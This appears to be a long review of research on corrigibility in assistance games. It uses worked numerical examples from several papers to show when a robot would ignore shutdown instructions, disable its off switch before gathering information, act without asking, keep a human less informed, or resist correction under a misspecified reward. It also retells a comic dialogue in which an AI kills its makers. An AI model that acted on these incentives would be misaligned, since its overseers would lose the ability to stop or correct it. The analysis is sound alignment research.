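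Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, change three assumptions of the original off-switch game: that it lasts one round, that the human is rational, and that asking her takes no effort. They also let the robot choose among several actions or do nothing for a round. The human can tell the robot to switch off but cannot force it to. The robot is corrigible if it gives her the chance to give that command and then complies.

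In one example, the game lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two possible actions. Action a is worth −1 each time and action b is worth 1, but the robot doesn't know this. It proposes a in the first round, and the human tells it to shut off. The robot correctly concludes that a is not worth doing. If the game had only one round and one possible action, the robot's best option would then be to switch itself off, which is worth 0.

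With 99 rounds left, the robot can do better by staying on. If it does nothing now and proposes b in the second round, the human will accept, and it can earn 1 in each remaining round, for a total of 99. Even if it gave b only a 1% chance of being worth 1, staying on would have an expected value of 0.99. If she rejected b as well, it would have lost nothing by proposing it. The robot's best policy is therefore to ignore the shutdown instruction, even though it has learned exactly what she meant to teach it about a.

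The instruction is still evidence that the plan is bad, but that evidence no longer implies that the robot should switch off, because the robot has other plans and time to try them.

Freedman and Gleave fix the example by giving the human a third reply, "wait", which rejects the proposal without shutting the robot off. A rational human will say "wait" if the robot has something useful left to do. If she tells it to shut off instead, it can infer that nothing else it might do is worthwhile, so it has no reason to stay on.

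Their second change undoes this repair. They suggest that a person might mistakenly shut the robot off 10% of the time when its plan is good. Suppose that b is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1. If it is worth −1, the human always says "shut off" when the robot proposes a. If it is worth 1, she says "wait" 90% of the time and "shut off" 10% of the time. After an instruction to shut off, the probability that b is good is

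0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/11.

If she also approves a good proposal 90% of the time and never approves a bad one, proposing b next is worth at least 1/11 × 0.9 × 99 = 8.1, while shutting off is worth 0. The robot is fairly sure that she meant what she said, but because the future is long, even a small chance that she made a mistake is worth exploring.

People are also likely to make more mistakes, because a robot that works over many rounds may ask them to judge long plans with many branches. Freedman and Gleave expect people to judge such plans less accurately than single actions, which would make the robot more willing to disregard the human. As a remedy, Freedman and Gleave suggest that she approve only plans that require the robot to ask her again before each small step. She can then judge each step reliably, but she has to answer many questions.

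### When questions take effort

Their third change is to add a penalty for each question, because someone has to listen to the proposal and think about it while the robot waits. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks whether to shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. It would never do anything unwelcome, but it would be so annoying that nobody would use it.

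As in the hotel examples, a robot facing a single decision asks only while Δ exceeds c, the cost of a question. If c is 0.5 and the robot's beliefs are normally distributed with a mean of 10, it asks when the standard deviation is 10 (Δ = 0.83) but not after it has fallen to 5 (Δ = 0.04).

Over many decisions, an answer can also help with later choices, so early questions are worth more than Δ alone. In the second hotel example, a question that cost 1 was not worth asking before a single stay. Suppose instead that Alice will need the same hotel ten times, and that each stay is worth the same to her. Booking all ten without asking is worth 10 × 40 = 400. Asking once and acting on the answer every time is worth 10 × 40.5 − 1 = 404, so Rob asks before the first stay. If Alice approves, he knows that the hotel is worth at least 0 to her, so Δ drops to zero and he never asks again.

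Each answer gives the robot less reason to ask again. Once it has learned all it expects to learn, it has no reason to ask, which is the problem of fully updated deference.

A robot that stops asking may still be corrigible. The original off-switch game treats acting without asking and disabling the switch as the same move. When answering questions takes effort, the two differ, because Rob can act without asking Alice and still leave the switch within her reach. Freedman and Gleave point out that such a robot would still value her feedback and shut off if she told it to. That holds as long as her instruction has enough influence on the robot, and both repeated play and human error can remove that influence.

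### Learning from other sources

A robot may also learn from sources other than the human's replies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned that it might then disable its off switch before consulting the human.

The first hotel example shows why the robot might disable the switch first. Alice again answers wrongly 5% of the time, and Rob could learn for certain from her old reviews whether she would like the hotel. If she refuses before he has read them, the expected value of booking falls to about −16, so he should not book on what he knows. But there is still a 7% chance the hotel is good, and good hotels are worth 30 on average. If he can stay on, read the reviews and book only if they are favourable, the expected value is about 2.2, compared with 0 for switching off.

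If Rob foresees this, he has a reason to put the switch out of Alice's reach before he starts reading the reviews. If he can read them without interruption, his decision is worth 18. If he reads them but Alice can still stop a good booking by mistake, it is worth 0.95 × 18 = 17.1. The difference of 0.9 is his incentive to disable the switch. This incentive would be zero if Alice never erred, and any trouble or risk in disabling the switch would reduce it.

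Realistic assistants have many sources of information about human preferences, including messages, records and the behaviour of other people. These sources make the assistant better informed, but they also make the human's answer less valuable to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left this problem to later research.

### Whether near-corrigible behaviour is enough

Freedman and Gleave find the way their robots fail somewhat reassuring. The robot that ignores the instruction to shut off does nothing for the rest of the round, rather than carrying out action a, and then asks about something else. They suggest that corrigibility may be a matter of degree and "may fail gracefully", so that a robot could break the strict definition but still avoid immediate catastrophe. They do not prove this, and they call for research on how to define such behaviour and how much protection it gives.

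In a comment on the post, Gleave goes further and doubts that strict corrigibility is desirable, since he would not want an assistant that sought approval for every minor action. He would prefer one that asks when it is really uncertain, provided its uncertainty is well calibrated, meaning it is right about as often as it expects to be.

The argument is persuasive for the 100-round example, but that robot's failure is mild for two reasons. The robot believes the human's verdict on *a* and disregards only her instruction to shut off. Doing nothing is also harmless in the example, which would not be true if the robot were overheating or somebody had hacked it.

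A robot that thinks the press itself was a mistake behaves differently. Rob, for example, still wanted to book the second hotel after Alice had refused it. Milli and colleagues' robots with missing features also do not pause, but replace the human's order with their own action, and on average the result can be worse than if they had obeyed. Gleave's proviso about calibration rules out these robots, but a robot with a missing feature may be unable to tell that it is badly calibrated.

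## When the human or the robot lacks information

Theorem 1 assumes that the human knows what the proposed action is worth to her. Wängberg and colleagues say that she knows this by definition, although a machine may process data much faster than she can. But U depends on facts as well as tastes. Alice knows how much she hates noise, but Rob may be the only one who has read that builders are working next door to the hotel. If he proposes the booking without mentioning them, she may approve it and later regret it.

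The argument that a robot should want to hear the human's answer also assumes that the robot hears her correctly, updates by Bayes' rule and maximises expected utility. If any of these assumptions fails, the robot may stop deferring to her even if it wants only what is best for her.

### The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, replace the single unknown U with a state of the world that neither player may see in full. The game goes like this:

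1. Chance picks a state S, using probabilities that both players know.
2. The human and the robot each receive a private observation that depends on S.
3. The robot makes one of its usual three moves, and the human replies if it defers.
4. Both players receive uₐ(S) if the action goes ahead and uₒ(S) if it does not.

As before, asking takes no effort and both players know the rules. The human is rational, but she can judge only from her own observation and what she can infer from the robot's decision to ask. Garber and colleagues look for the pair of policies with the highest expected payoff.

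In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The robot writes code that is compatible with only one of the versions, and only the robot knows whether the code is "legacy" (for 1.0) or "modern" (for 2.0). All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
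|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code merely fails on the newer one.

Suppose the robot always asks. On version 1.0, the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she presses the switch. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 on average, so she allows it. The pair earns an average of (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

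Her answers help with modern code, because she prevents the crash and allows the successful run. Asking about modern code is worth 2.5, while running it without asking is worth 0. But she stops legacy code on version 1.0, where it would have worked, and allows it on version 2.0, where it fails. Asking about legacy code is therefore worth −0.5, compared with 1 for running it without asking, so Δ is −1.5.

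The best policy for the robot is to run legacy code immediately and ask about modern code. This raises the expected payoff from 1 to 1.75, and no other pair of policies does as well. The human never reasons incorrectly, since each press is correct given what she can see. The robot runs legacy code without asking her because it knows whether the code is legacy or modern and she does not.

Under this policy, asking also becomes a signal. Whenever the robot asks, she can infer that the code is modern.

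### How much the human needs to know

The original result can hold even when the human is quite unsure what the action is worth. Garber and colleagues prove that if the robot's observation provides no information about the state beyond what the human's observation already provides, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the robot always defers. Theorem 1 is a special case, because the robot in the original game has no private information.

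Conversely, if the human has no useful information that the robot lacks, there is an optimal pair in which the robot never defers.

It would be natural to expect that between these extremes, telling the human more makes the robot defer more. A second version of the file example shows that this can fail. There are now three equally likely system versions and two equally likely types of code:

| | Type A | Type B |
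|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, she stops everything on 1.0 and 1.1 and allows everything on 2.0. The robot's best policy is to ask every time, and the pair earns 1.

If she can see the full version number, she starts to allow code on version 1.1, where it is worth 0.5 on average, and still stops it on 1.0. This is right for type B but wrong for type A on the two older versions, since she stops the run worth 1 and allows the one worth −2. The robot therefore runs type A without asking and asks only about type B. The expected payoff rises to 4/3, but the robot now asks half as often.

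Making the robot less informed can backfire too. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the longer version of the paper, has an example in which a robot offers to fix the bugs in a programmer's code. The programmer is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, and the code is equally likely to have few, some or many bugs:

| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
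| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

A robot that can distinguish "few", "some" and "many" bugs asks unless there are many, in which case everyone welcomes its help. A robot that cannot tell "some" from "many" asks only when there are few and otherwise goes ahead. It accepts an occasional loss of 1 with an expert because the expert could not tell the two cases apart either, and so would allow both or stop both.

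In these examples, better information lets the players carry out the action in a set of cases that yields a higher payoff. They choose that set only for its payoff, so reaching it may require more asking or less.

The same reversals occur when the human judges only by her own observation and ignores what the robot's decision to ask reveals. Extra information can then even reduce the payoff. In one example, a coarse observation leads her to allow an action that is worth 2 in one case and −3 in another, and the robot asks only in the good case. With a finer observation, she sees that the action is bad on average and stops it in both cases, so the expected payoff falls from 1/2 to 1/3. A robot helping her would have an incentive to keep her less informed.

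### Why a few messages can reduce deference

When missing information causes problems, an obvious remedy to try is letting the players communicate. Garber and colleagues add one round of messages before the robot chooses, and sending a message doesn't lower the payoff. Both players have the same payoff, so neither has a reason to lie, but the number of different messages they can send may be limited.

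Allowing more messages never lowers the expected payoff under the best policies, because the players can always ignore the extra ones. Better observations never lower it either, which is the two-player counterpart of Good's theorem that free information cannot hurt. Neither result implies that the robot will ask more often.

The proof that the robot may ask less often uses an abstract game, which is easier to follow when restated as another problem about running code. The robot sees which of three types of code it has written, and the human sees which of four equally likely computers she is using.

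| | Type 1 (25%) | Type 2 (25%) | Type 3 (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer A | +20 | −40 | −2 |
| Computer B | −40 | +20 | −2 |
| Computer C | −40 | −40 | +3 |
| Computer D | +40 | +40 | +20 |

Without messages, she can safely allow the code only on computer D. The robot always asks, and the expected payoff is 7.5. If it ran type 3 without asking and asked about the rest, the expected payoff would be 7.375.

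When the robot has two messages, it uses them to tell her whether the code is type 1 or type 2, so she can allow type 1 on A and D, and type 2 on B and D. That leaves no message for type 3. If type 3 shared a message with type 2, she would allow it on B, where it loses 2, and stop it on C, where it earns 3. Asking about type 3 would be worth 4.5, while running it unasked is worth 4.75. The robot therefore runs type 3 without asking, so it acts unasked half the time.

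| Messages available to the robot | Best policy | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | Always ask | 7.5 |
| Two | Ask about types 1 and 2, run type 3 unasked | 9.875 |
| Three | Always ask | 10.375 |

The published example sets the payoff for type 3 on computer C at 2, which yields only a tie, because the robot with two messages could do equally well by always asking. Raising the payoff to 3 removes the tie and confirms the result. The drop in deference can also be much larger. If types 1 and 2 are rarer and the stakes in those cases are proportionally higher, a robot that always asked before it had the messages will hardly ever ask once it has them.

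Deferring is optimal again in the last row because the robot can now report everything it has seen. Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is optimal whenever the robot has at least as many messages as possible observations. In the first file example, the robot needs only to label the code "legacy" or "modern". The human then allows exactly the runs that work, and the expected payoff rises from 1.75 to 2.

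If the human can tell the robot everything she has seen, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the robot never defers, because it can make the decision she would have made. But limiting what she can say does not reliably make the robot defer more. In one example, it defers less when she cannot send it any messages.

### How far private information damages the claim

These robots skip the question when doing so raises the human's expected payoff. In the first file example, a human who insisted on being asked every time would lose 0.75 on average. Garber and colleagues argue that there is still reason to object, because the payoff in the model may leave out some of what she cares about. If she also minds losing control of her computer, or the payoffs in the table are slightly wrong, the policy with the highest score may not be the one she would choose.

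Their result refutes the idea that a robot uncertain about a rational person's preferences will always leave her the final decision. Private information about anything relevant can stop the robot from deferring to her, even in a single round where asking her carries no penalty. They also note that the powerful systems people most want to be able to switch off are likely to know far more than their users, because these systems have more sensors and compute faster.

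Garber and colleagues built these examples to prove that the effects are possible, and they leave open whether such payoffs are common in practice. They also study only players who have found the best policies, and in the longer version of the paper they prove that finding such policies is computationally hard in general. A trained system might therefore defer more or less often than the theory predicts.

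Full reporting is a remedy, but it demands a lot of the human. The theorem counts an observation as reported once there is a message for it, and assumes that the human can work out everything that follows. But a robot that has read 10,000 documents can send them all to Alice, and she will still not know what they imply about the hotel. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on when AI systems treat human overrides as interference, calls deference "hostage to the information architecture". The phrase refers to robots that have other ways to learn what people want, but it also fits these examples.

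### A robot that would rather not ask

Neth argues that real AI agents may neither maximise expected utility nor be certain that they will update by Bayes' rule, although Good's theorem requires both.

Some decision theories let an agent give extra weight to bad outcomes. In Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, the agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 25%.

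Neth gives no figures for this argument, but a small example shows how it works. Suppose that Rob has a plan that is equally likely to be worth 10 or −30 to Alice, and that her answer is wrong 10% of the time. If he asks and follows her answer, there is a 5% chance of −30, a 50% chance of 0 and a 45% chance of 10. The expected utility is 3, so an ordinary robot would ask. With r(p) = p², the value of asking is

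−30 + 0.95² × 30 + 0.45² × 10 = −0.9.

Staying off is worth 0, so Rob prefers not to ask.

Oddly, he would follow her answer if he heard it. After a "yes", there is a 90% chance that the plan is good, so he would value it at −30 + 0.9² × 40 = 2.4 and go ahead. He can foresee this before asking, and he considers the small chance of being misled into the worst outcome too great a risk, so he avoids her answer even though it is free.

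This is a mild failure for off-switch safety, because Rob stays off rather than acting unasked, which he values at −20. His risk aversion also makes him slower to act on his own in similar cases. If benefit and harm are equally likely and the human errs 10% of the time, a risk-neutral robot acts without asking when the possible benefit is more than 9 times the possible harm. Rob does so only when it is more than about 14 times the harm.

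Neth next considers a robot with imprecise probabilities, which uses a range of probabilities because its evidence does not support a single figure. Suppose Rob knows only that Alice answers correctly between 70% and 100% of the time, and he judges each option by the least favourable figure in that range. If she is right with probability q, asking about the same plan has an expected utility of 20q − 15. At 70% the expected utility is −1, so he stays off again, although at 85% it would be 2.

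Self-doubt is more dangerous. Suppose that Rob is 99% sure that a plan is worth 10 to Alice and gives a 1% chance to its being worth −10. He can get evidence that settles the question, but there is a probability q that he will read it backwards. Acting at once is worth 9.8. Looking at the evidence first is worth

(1 − q) × 9.9 − q × 0.1 = 9.9 − 10q.

If q is above 1%, he does better by going ahead without looking. If he were 99.9% sure of the plan, the limit would fall to 0.1%.

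Neth has two reasons to expect such doubts. First, exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable, and so, in general, is approximating it, so a practical system will sometimes update incorrectly. Second, an advanced system would realise that it is a physical machine whose updating might fail. However small the chance of failure, there is some decision in which an agent that maximises expected utility should refuse free information.

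None of this contradicts Theorem 1 in the setting for which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved it. In that setting, the human's decision is always right and final, so deferring to her does at least as well as acting or switching off, whatever the value of U. A robot therefore has no reason to prefer acting or switching off to deferring, even if it dislikes risk or has only a range of probabilities. The same is true of a robot that doubts its own reasoning, because it does not have to interpret anything when she cuts the power.

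Neth's first argument therefore holds only if answers can mislead or the robot decides for itself after hearing them. He partly accepts this in a footnote, saying that the two kinds of failure depend on whether Alice's answer takes effect automatically. A physical switch is closer to the automatic case, while a request typed to an assistant takes effect only through the assistant's own reasoning.

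### A robot that may misread the answer

The second argument grants all of Good's assumptions but drops the further assumption that Rob has reliable access to Alice's preferences. Rob might hear "no" when Alice said "yes". She might lie, deceive herself about what she wants, or send a misleading signal for strategic reasons. The limits worked out earlier for a human who errs also apply when Rob mishears the answer, so in the second hotel example he books without asking if the chance of a wrong signal exceeds about 1.2%.

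Neth uses the same example to show the difference between hearing Alice's answer and being bound by it. If the signal is wrong 2% of the time, deferring is worth about 39.7. Hearing the signal and then choosing freely is worth 40, the same as booking at once, because Rob would book the room whatever he heard.

This weakens the original claim more than the argument about risk and self-doubt does, because it needs no unusual decision theory and can lead the robot to act when the human has said no. It is also less new, since Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already shown that errors can make Δ negative. Neth adds that perfect human judgement would not be enough, because the robot would also have to be sure that it had understood the human.

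### Replies

One answer to the first argument is that designers should not give agents these decision rules if the rules make the agents harder to switch off. Neth calls this reasonable, but he replies that many people care about risk and ambiguity and may want AI agents to do the same, so giving this up is a significant loss. If the off switch is the only concern, the answer still seems to work, since designers can choose a different decision rule and accept the loss. But this answer does not address self-doubt, because designers cannot choose to build a machine whose updating never fails.

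Designers might try to make the robot ignore the possibility that people's signals are misleading. Neth doubts that their training methods would always allow this. He adds that an agent that could not account for people misleading it would do poorly at many useful tasks, such as playing Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and bluff. A false model of people can also cause the robot to fail to defer to them.

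Others would say that Rob is right to overrule a signal that is probably wrong. Neth agrees, provided that Rob's prior is reasonable. But he objects that the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly, and they now have to specify a correct prior over those preferences, which is presumably just as hard. Benavoli and colleagues ask, but do not answer, whether designers could use what they know about human utility to build priors that favour deferring. Such a prior would still have to be accurate enough for the robot to be useful.

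Failures to defer might also be rare, but Neth replies that nobody has good grounds to be confident of this, because misleading signals are common, and that a single failure could be irreversible. He borrows Russell's example of a plan that stops climate change but turns the sky permanently orange. Rob, the robot, is confident that people will accept the orange sky and suspects that he might misunderstand their answer, so he goes ahead without deferring to them.

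A large possible harm, however, gives Rob a strong reason to ask, unless his prior makes that harm extremely unlikely. Suppose the plan is worth 100 if people accept an orange sky and −5,000 if they hate it, and he misreads them 2% of the time. If he thinks there is a 1% chance that they will hate it, acting at once is worth 49 and asking is worth 96, so he asks. He skips the question only if he puts that chance below about 0.04%.

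Neth ends with a dilemma about proving that an AI will defer. A proof that relies on strong assumptions, such as certainty of Bayesian updating and perfect access to human preferences, may not apply to real systems. Weaker assumptions apply to more systems but prove much less. Neth does not reject the broader approach of teaching machines what people want instead of giving them a fixed reward function. With that approach, Rob still has a reason to ask in the orange-sky case under a wide range of priors, but there is no guarantee that his prior is one of them.

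## The objection that a confident, mistaken AI would resist correction in order to help

In the orange-sky example, Rob asks first unless he is extremely sure that people will accept his plan. The main objection to CIRL is that a robot could be this sure and still be wrong. Such a robot sincerely tries to give people what they want and does not care about its own survival, but its model of what they want is mistaken. When someone reaches for the off switch, it concludes that she is about to harm herself by mistake, and it stops her for her own good.

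A robot that is uncertain about what people want has a reason to accept shutdown, which protects people, but they need the off switch most when the robot is mistaken and confident that it is right.

### A robot that is 99% sure

Suppose a plan is worth either 10 or −10 to the human, and she answers wrongly 5% of the time. The robot is 99% sure that the plan is good, but only 60% of the plans it is this sure about are good.

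| | By the robot's reckoning | In truth |
|---|---|---|
| Acting without asking | 9.8 | 2.0 |
| Deferring | 9.4 | 5.5 |
| Gain from deferring (Δ) | −0.4 | 3.5 |

The robot values deferring at 0.99 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.01 × 0.05 × 10 = 9.4. With the true probabilities, the value is 0.6 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.05 × 10 = 5.5. The robot goes ahead because it expects her mistakes to do more harm than her advice does good, and she ends up 3.5 worse off on average than if it had deferred.

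Let p be the robot's probability that the plan is good, and ε the human's error rate. Her mistaken presses lose pε × 10 on average, and her correct ones save (1 − p)(1 − ε) × 10. The two are equal when ε = 1 − p. So when the possible benefit and harm are equal and the robot thinks the plan is probably good, it defers only if the human's error rate is below its own estimated chance of being wrong. This robot acts without asking because the human's error rate is 5% and it puts its own at 1%. It would ask if it knew that its own error rate is really 40%.

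If she manages to press the switch anyway, the robot's probability that the plan is good becomes

0.99 × 0.05 / (0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95) ≈ 0.84.

The robot does treat the press as evidence, since its confidence that the plan is good drops from 99% to 84%. But it still calculates that she has probably made a mistake, and it values the plan at about 6.8. The plan is actually good only 7% of the time when she presses the switch.

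She could press again. If the robot thinks her mistakes are independent, a second press lowers its confidence to about 22%, and it stops. If it thinks one misunderstanding explains both presses, it learns nothing new from the second. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that an agent that cares about human preferences is unlikely to be indifferent to disobeying a shutdown request. It also considers the kind of agent this objection is about, one that is badly confused about those preferences even when people state them emphatically.

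A long record of off-switch presses may not expose the robot's error. The robot expects the human to stop about 6% of such plans, but she would in fact stop 41%. It can attribute the difference either to its own poor judgement or to hers. If it keeps its 99% confidence, it can fit the record by raising its estimate of her error rate from 5% to about 41%, which gives it even less reason to defer. Filan asked Hadfield-Menell whether a robot could tell an irrational person from one who knows something the robot doesn't, and Hadfield-Menell answered that in at least some cases it could not. Armstrong and Mindermann identified the same difficulty.

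### Carey's games

The 99% confidence in this example might come from evidence that happened to be misleading, in which case more evidence would correct it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) studies misspecification, an error in the robot's built-in assumptions that its learning cannot repair.

In Carey's first game, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The reward parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. She recommends an action, and the robot then decides. In 10% of games, a programmer has accidentally reversed a sign, so the robot values the risky action at 2 + 52θ. The robot does not know that such an error is possible.

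| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Risky action, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, as the faulty robot values it | 2 | 54 |

A working robot takes the human's advice, because her recommendation reveals θ and the best action depends on θ. A faulty robot prefers the risky action whatever θ is, so her recommendation can't change its choice. In 5% of games, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and she loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the average. Even if she gives the best possible advice, the other 95% of games contribute only 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 = 1.45, so the game is worth −1.05 to her.

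Carey then adds a shutdown button. Once the robot has started on the risky action, the human can order it to shut down, which is worth 0. The faulty robot ignores her because it expects to earn at least 2 by continuing. It can explain the order as one of the random actions it assumes she takes up to 1% of the time. The robot began the game entirely unsure whether θ was 0 or 1, but this uncertainty does not help her, because neither value gives the robot a reason to stop.

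The result changes if designers hard-code the robot to shut down when the human tells it to. Suppose she always recommends the safe action and orders a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one. A working robot then yields 1 and a faulty one 0, for an average of 0.9. She can do better by recommending the risky action when θ is 0 and letting the robot finish it. This raises the average to 1.45, which is 2.5 more than she could get from a robot that decides for itself whether to obey.

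Hard-coding works here only because the robot cannot avoid the button. In another version, the faulty robot can take a detour on which nobody can order it to shut down. It does so because it knows that people sometimes press buttons by mistake, and the loss of 50 occurs again. Carey tried to remove this incentive by rewarding the robot for shutting down. When the shutdown reward was large, even a working robot shut down and did nothing useful. When it equalled what the robot expected from continuing, the robot took the detour if that earned a trivial reward, but not if it carried a small penalty.

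This is consistent with the earlier theorems. Theorem 1 and the proof by Milli and colleagues that the best robot never does worse than an obedient one both assume that the robot has the correct posterior. The faulty robot has the wrong reward function, so its posterior is wrong and does not approach the truth as evidence comes in. Carey points out that a wrong prior would cause the same problem.

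Carey chose the figures of 10% and 50 to illustrate the point, not to estimate how often such errors occur. If the probability of the sign error were below about 5.9%, the game would be worth playing even with a robot that ignored the button. But a robot hard-coded to obey would still be worth more, by 25 times the probability of the error.

The trial period that Milli and colleagues proposed would catch this error if the game were repeated. A human with θ = 1 keeps recommending the safe action, which the faulty robot can never explain, so it would keep obeying her. Carey describes another error that the trial would miss. Suppose a robot's software files "switch off" and "go to standby" under one label and always carries out the second. During the trial, its owner repeatedly chooses that label and the robot predicts her choices perfectly, so it concludes that its model is sound. From then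 on, it goes on standby whenever she wants it off.

Carey argues more broadly that people want a shutdown button for when everything else has failed. If designers made no mistakes in the prior or the reward function, the theorems would apply, but the button would matter much less. To be safe without a separate mechanism, the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter. Designers could only approximate this, and every approximation would have to be right. *The Veto Variable* (2026) repeats the point, warning that an agent with a wrong prior can remain "incorrigible inside the very framework built to prevent it".

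### Fully updated deference

Carey's robot is wrong from the start and cannot learn otherwise. Eliezer Yudkowsky had a more general worry about what any such robot will do once it has finished learning. This worry comes from *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment.

The entry describes an AI that gives equal probability to three possible goals, U₁, U₂ and U₃. No single outcome is nearly best for all three. The AI believes that its programmers know which goal is right and would pursue something close to it if they switched the AI off. It starts pursuing U₁, then sees the programmers walking towards the shutdown button. It concludes that U₁ was wrong and now gives U₂ and U₃ 50% each.

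The AI could gamble on one of the two, look for a compromise, or shut down and leave the matter to people. Let m be the best compromise, and let v₂ and v₃ be what people would achieve if U₂ or U₃ were right. Shutting down is better than the compromise if

½U₂(m) + ½U₃(m) < ½U₂(v₂) + ½U₃(v₃).

Suppose the AI would achieve 10 by pursuing the right goal and 0 by pursuing the wrong one, the compromise is worth 6 either way, and people would achieve 7 without the AI's help. Guessing between the two goals is worth 5 on average, so the AI prefers shutting down to either guessing or compromising. It prefers this even though it considers people less capable than itself, because they know what to aim for. With a hundred possible goals, a compromise would suit each one less well, and the case for shutting down would be stronger.

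The argument so far supports CIRL, but the AI could also avoid being switched off, study people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal itself. If studying people uses up 1 unit of value, this option is worth 9, compared with 7 for shutting down. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain. The robot that wanted to read Alice's hotel reviews before accepting her refusal reasoned the same way.

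The problem combines two claims that are easier to judge separately. The first is that the AI reaches a point where it expects no further evidence to be worth collecting. It then behaves like an AI with a fixed goal, even if it is still uncertain. The robot in the office-supplies game did this in its second phase.

The second claim is that the AI will probably settle on the wrong goal. Its designers supply the rule it uses to infer values from evidence, and if that rule is wrong, more evidence takes the AI closer to the wrong answer. Yudkowsky judges in his entry that any rule people knew how to write down in 2017 would lead to a goal very far from what they really value. The entry offers no proof of this judgement, which is about the state of research at the time.

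The first claim alone is not much of a problem. If the right goal is U₂ or U₃, an AI that refuses to shut down gives people 9, compared with the 7 they would have achieved without it. If the right goal is one the AI never considered, it still expects 9, but people may get nothing or something terrible. They also cannot repair the rule. The AI expects a new rule to lead it away from what it now regards as its proper goal, so it resists for the same reason that the coffee robot resists a change to tea.

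Arbital explains why the problem can't be repaired by making the AI believe that it has nothing more to learn from watching people. The AI defers only if it believes that people act on the right goal, and in that case their actions reveal the goal. If their actions reveal nothing because one course of action suits every remaining goal, the AI can take that course itself, and probably do it better. If people's actions have nothing to do with the right goal, the AI has no reason to defer to them.

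Designers would like an AI that takes a press of the off switch as a sign that even the conclusions it would reach after all possible learning would be worse than what people would do without it. But an AI that could draw this inference would normally correct its conclusions and carry on. The entry compares this to Death in Damascus, a puzzle in which a nearly perfect predictor tells a traveller that he will die in whichever city he chooses. Some decision theories can represent a person who expects every choice to be wrong, and the entry suggests them as a direction for research without claiming that any would work.

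Scott Alexander's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, October 2022) retells the problem as a short comic dialogue. An AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is uncertain only about which colour that is. When its makers try to shut it down, they argue that if they survive, the universe will at least contain plenty of the right colour. The AI asks them their favourite colour, thanks them, kills them and makes red paperclips. This AI resembles the agent that Soares and colleagues described, which was willing to learn whether people preferred opiates or stimulants but not whether they wanted to be drugged.

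### Can the prior include the truth?

Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, sent Alexander several replies, and Astral Codex Ten printed them with Yudkowsky's answers.

Yudkowsky and Russell first disagreed about whether anyone knows how to build an AI that plays an assistance game. Yudkowsky doubts that developers can point a trained neural network at anything in the outside world, even paperclips. Russell answered that this is a problem with one kind of AI, and that future systems may combine neural networks with parts that people program directly. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that the off-switch argument applies only to an AI that is already trying to maximise a person's utility, and calls building one "a difficult open problem". The rest of the debate assumes that somebody has built such an AI.

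Russell's main reply is that the paperclip AI is certain of something absurd. It could be this certain only if its designers had given zero probability to every goal other than paperclips in one of three colours, which he says should never happen. A sensible designer starts with a weak prior, which spreads probability widely and excludes nothing, and lets the evidence narrow it.

This reply works well against Carey's game as it stands. Suppose that the faulty robot gives a 1% probability to its programmers having reversed the sign, and that it expects a mistaken shutdown order 0.5% of the time. Before the order, it gives a probability of 0.5% to the case in which the sign is reversed and θ is 1, which is the only case where she should want it to stop. After the order, the probability of that case is

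0.005 × 0.995 / (0.005 × 0.995 + 0.995 × 0.005) = 0.5.

Continuing is now worth about 0.5 × (−50) + 0.5 × 28 = −11, so the robot shuts down. A little doubt about its reward function is enough to make the robot obey the order, as intended in the off-switch game.

How much doubt the AI needs before it shuts down depends on how reliable it thinks she is. Here, it shuts down if it gives the sign error a probability above about 0.6%. If it expected mistaken shutdown orders 5% of the time, the threshold would rise to about 5.6%.

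The prior also has to include the mistake that was actually made. A designer who thinks of reversed signs can allow for them, and would probably check for them as well. The software that confused "switch off" with "standby" could not represent the difference between them, so its prior could not give that mistake any probability. A prior over every possible computer program would leave nothing out, but nobody can calculate with one. Even a prior that includes the truth may not be enough, because if it favours Armstrong and Mindermann's mirror image, in which a person always chooses what she likes least, observing more of her choices will not correct it.

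Russell also argues that the prior need not be perfect. If it excludes the true goal but includes one that is 0.1% different, meaning that people get at least 99.9% of the value they could have had, they are still probably far better off than they would be by their own efforts. That is right when the difference is measured in the value people receive, but a small error in the design can cause a large error in the reward. Carey's faulty reward function differs from the correct one by a single sign and matches it exactly whenever θ is 0, yet when θ is 1 it turns a loss of 50 into an apparent gain of 54.

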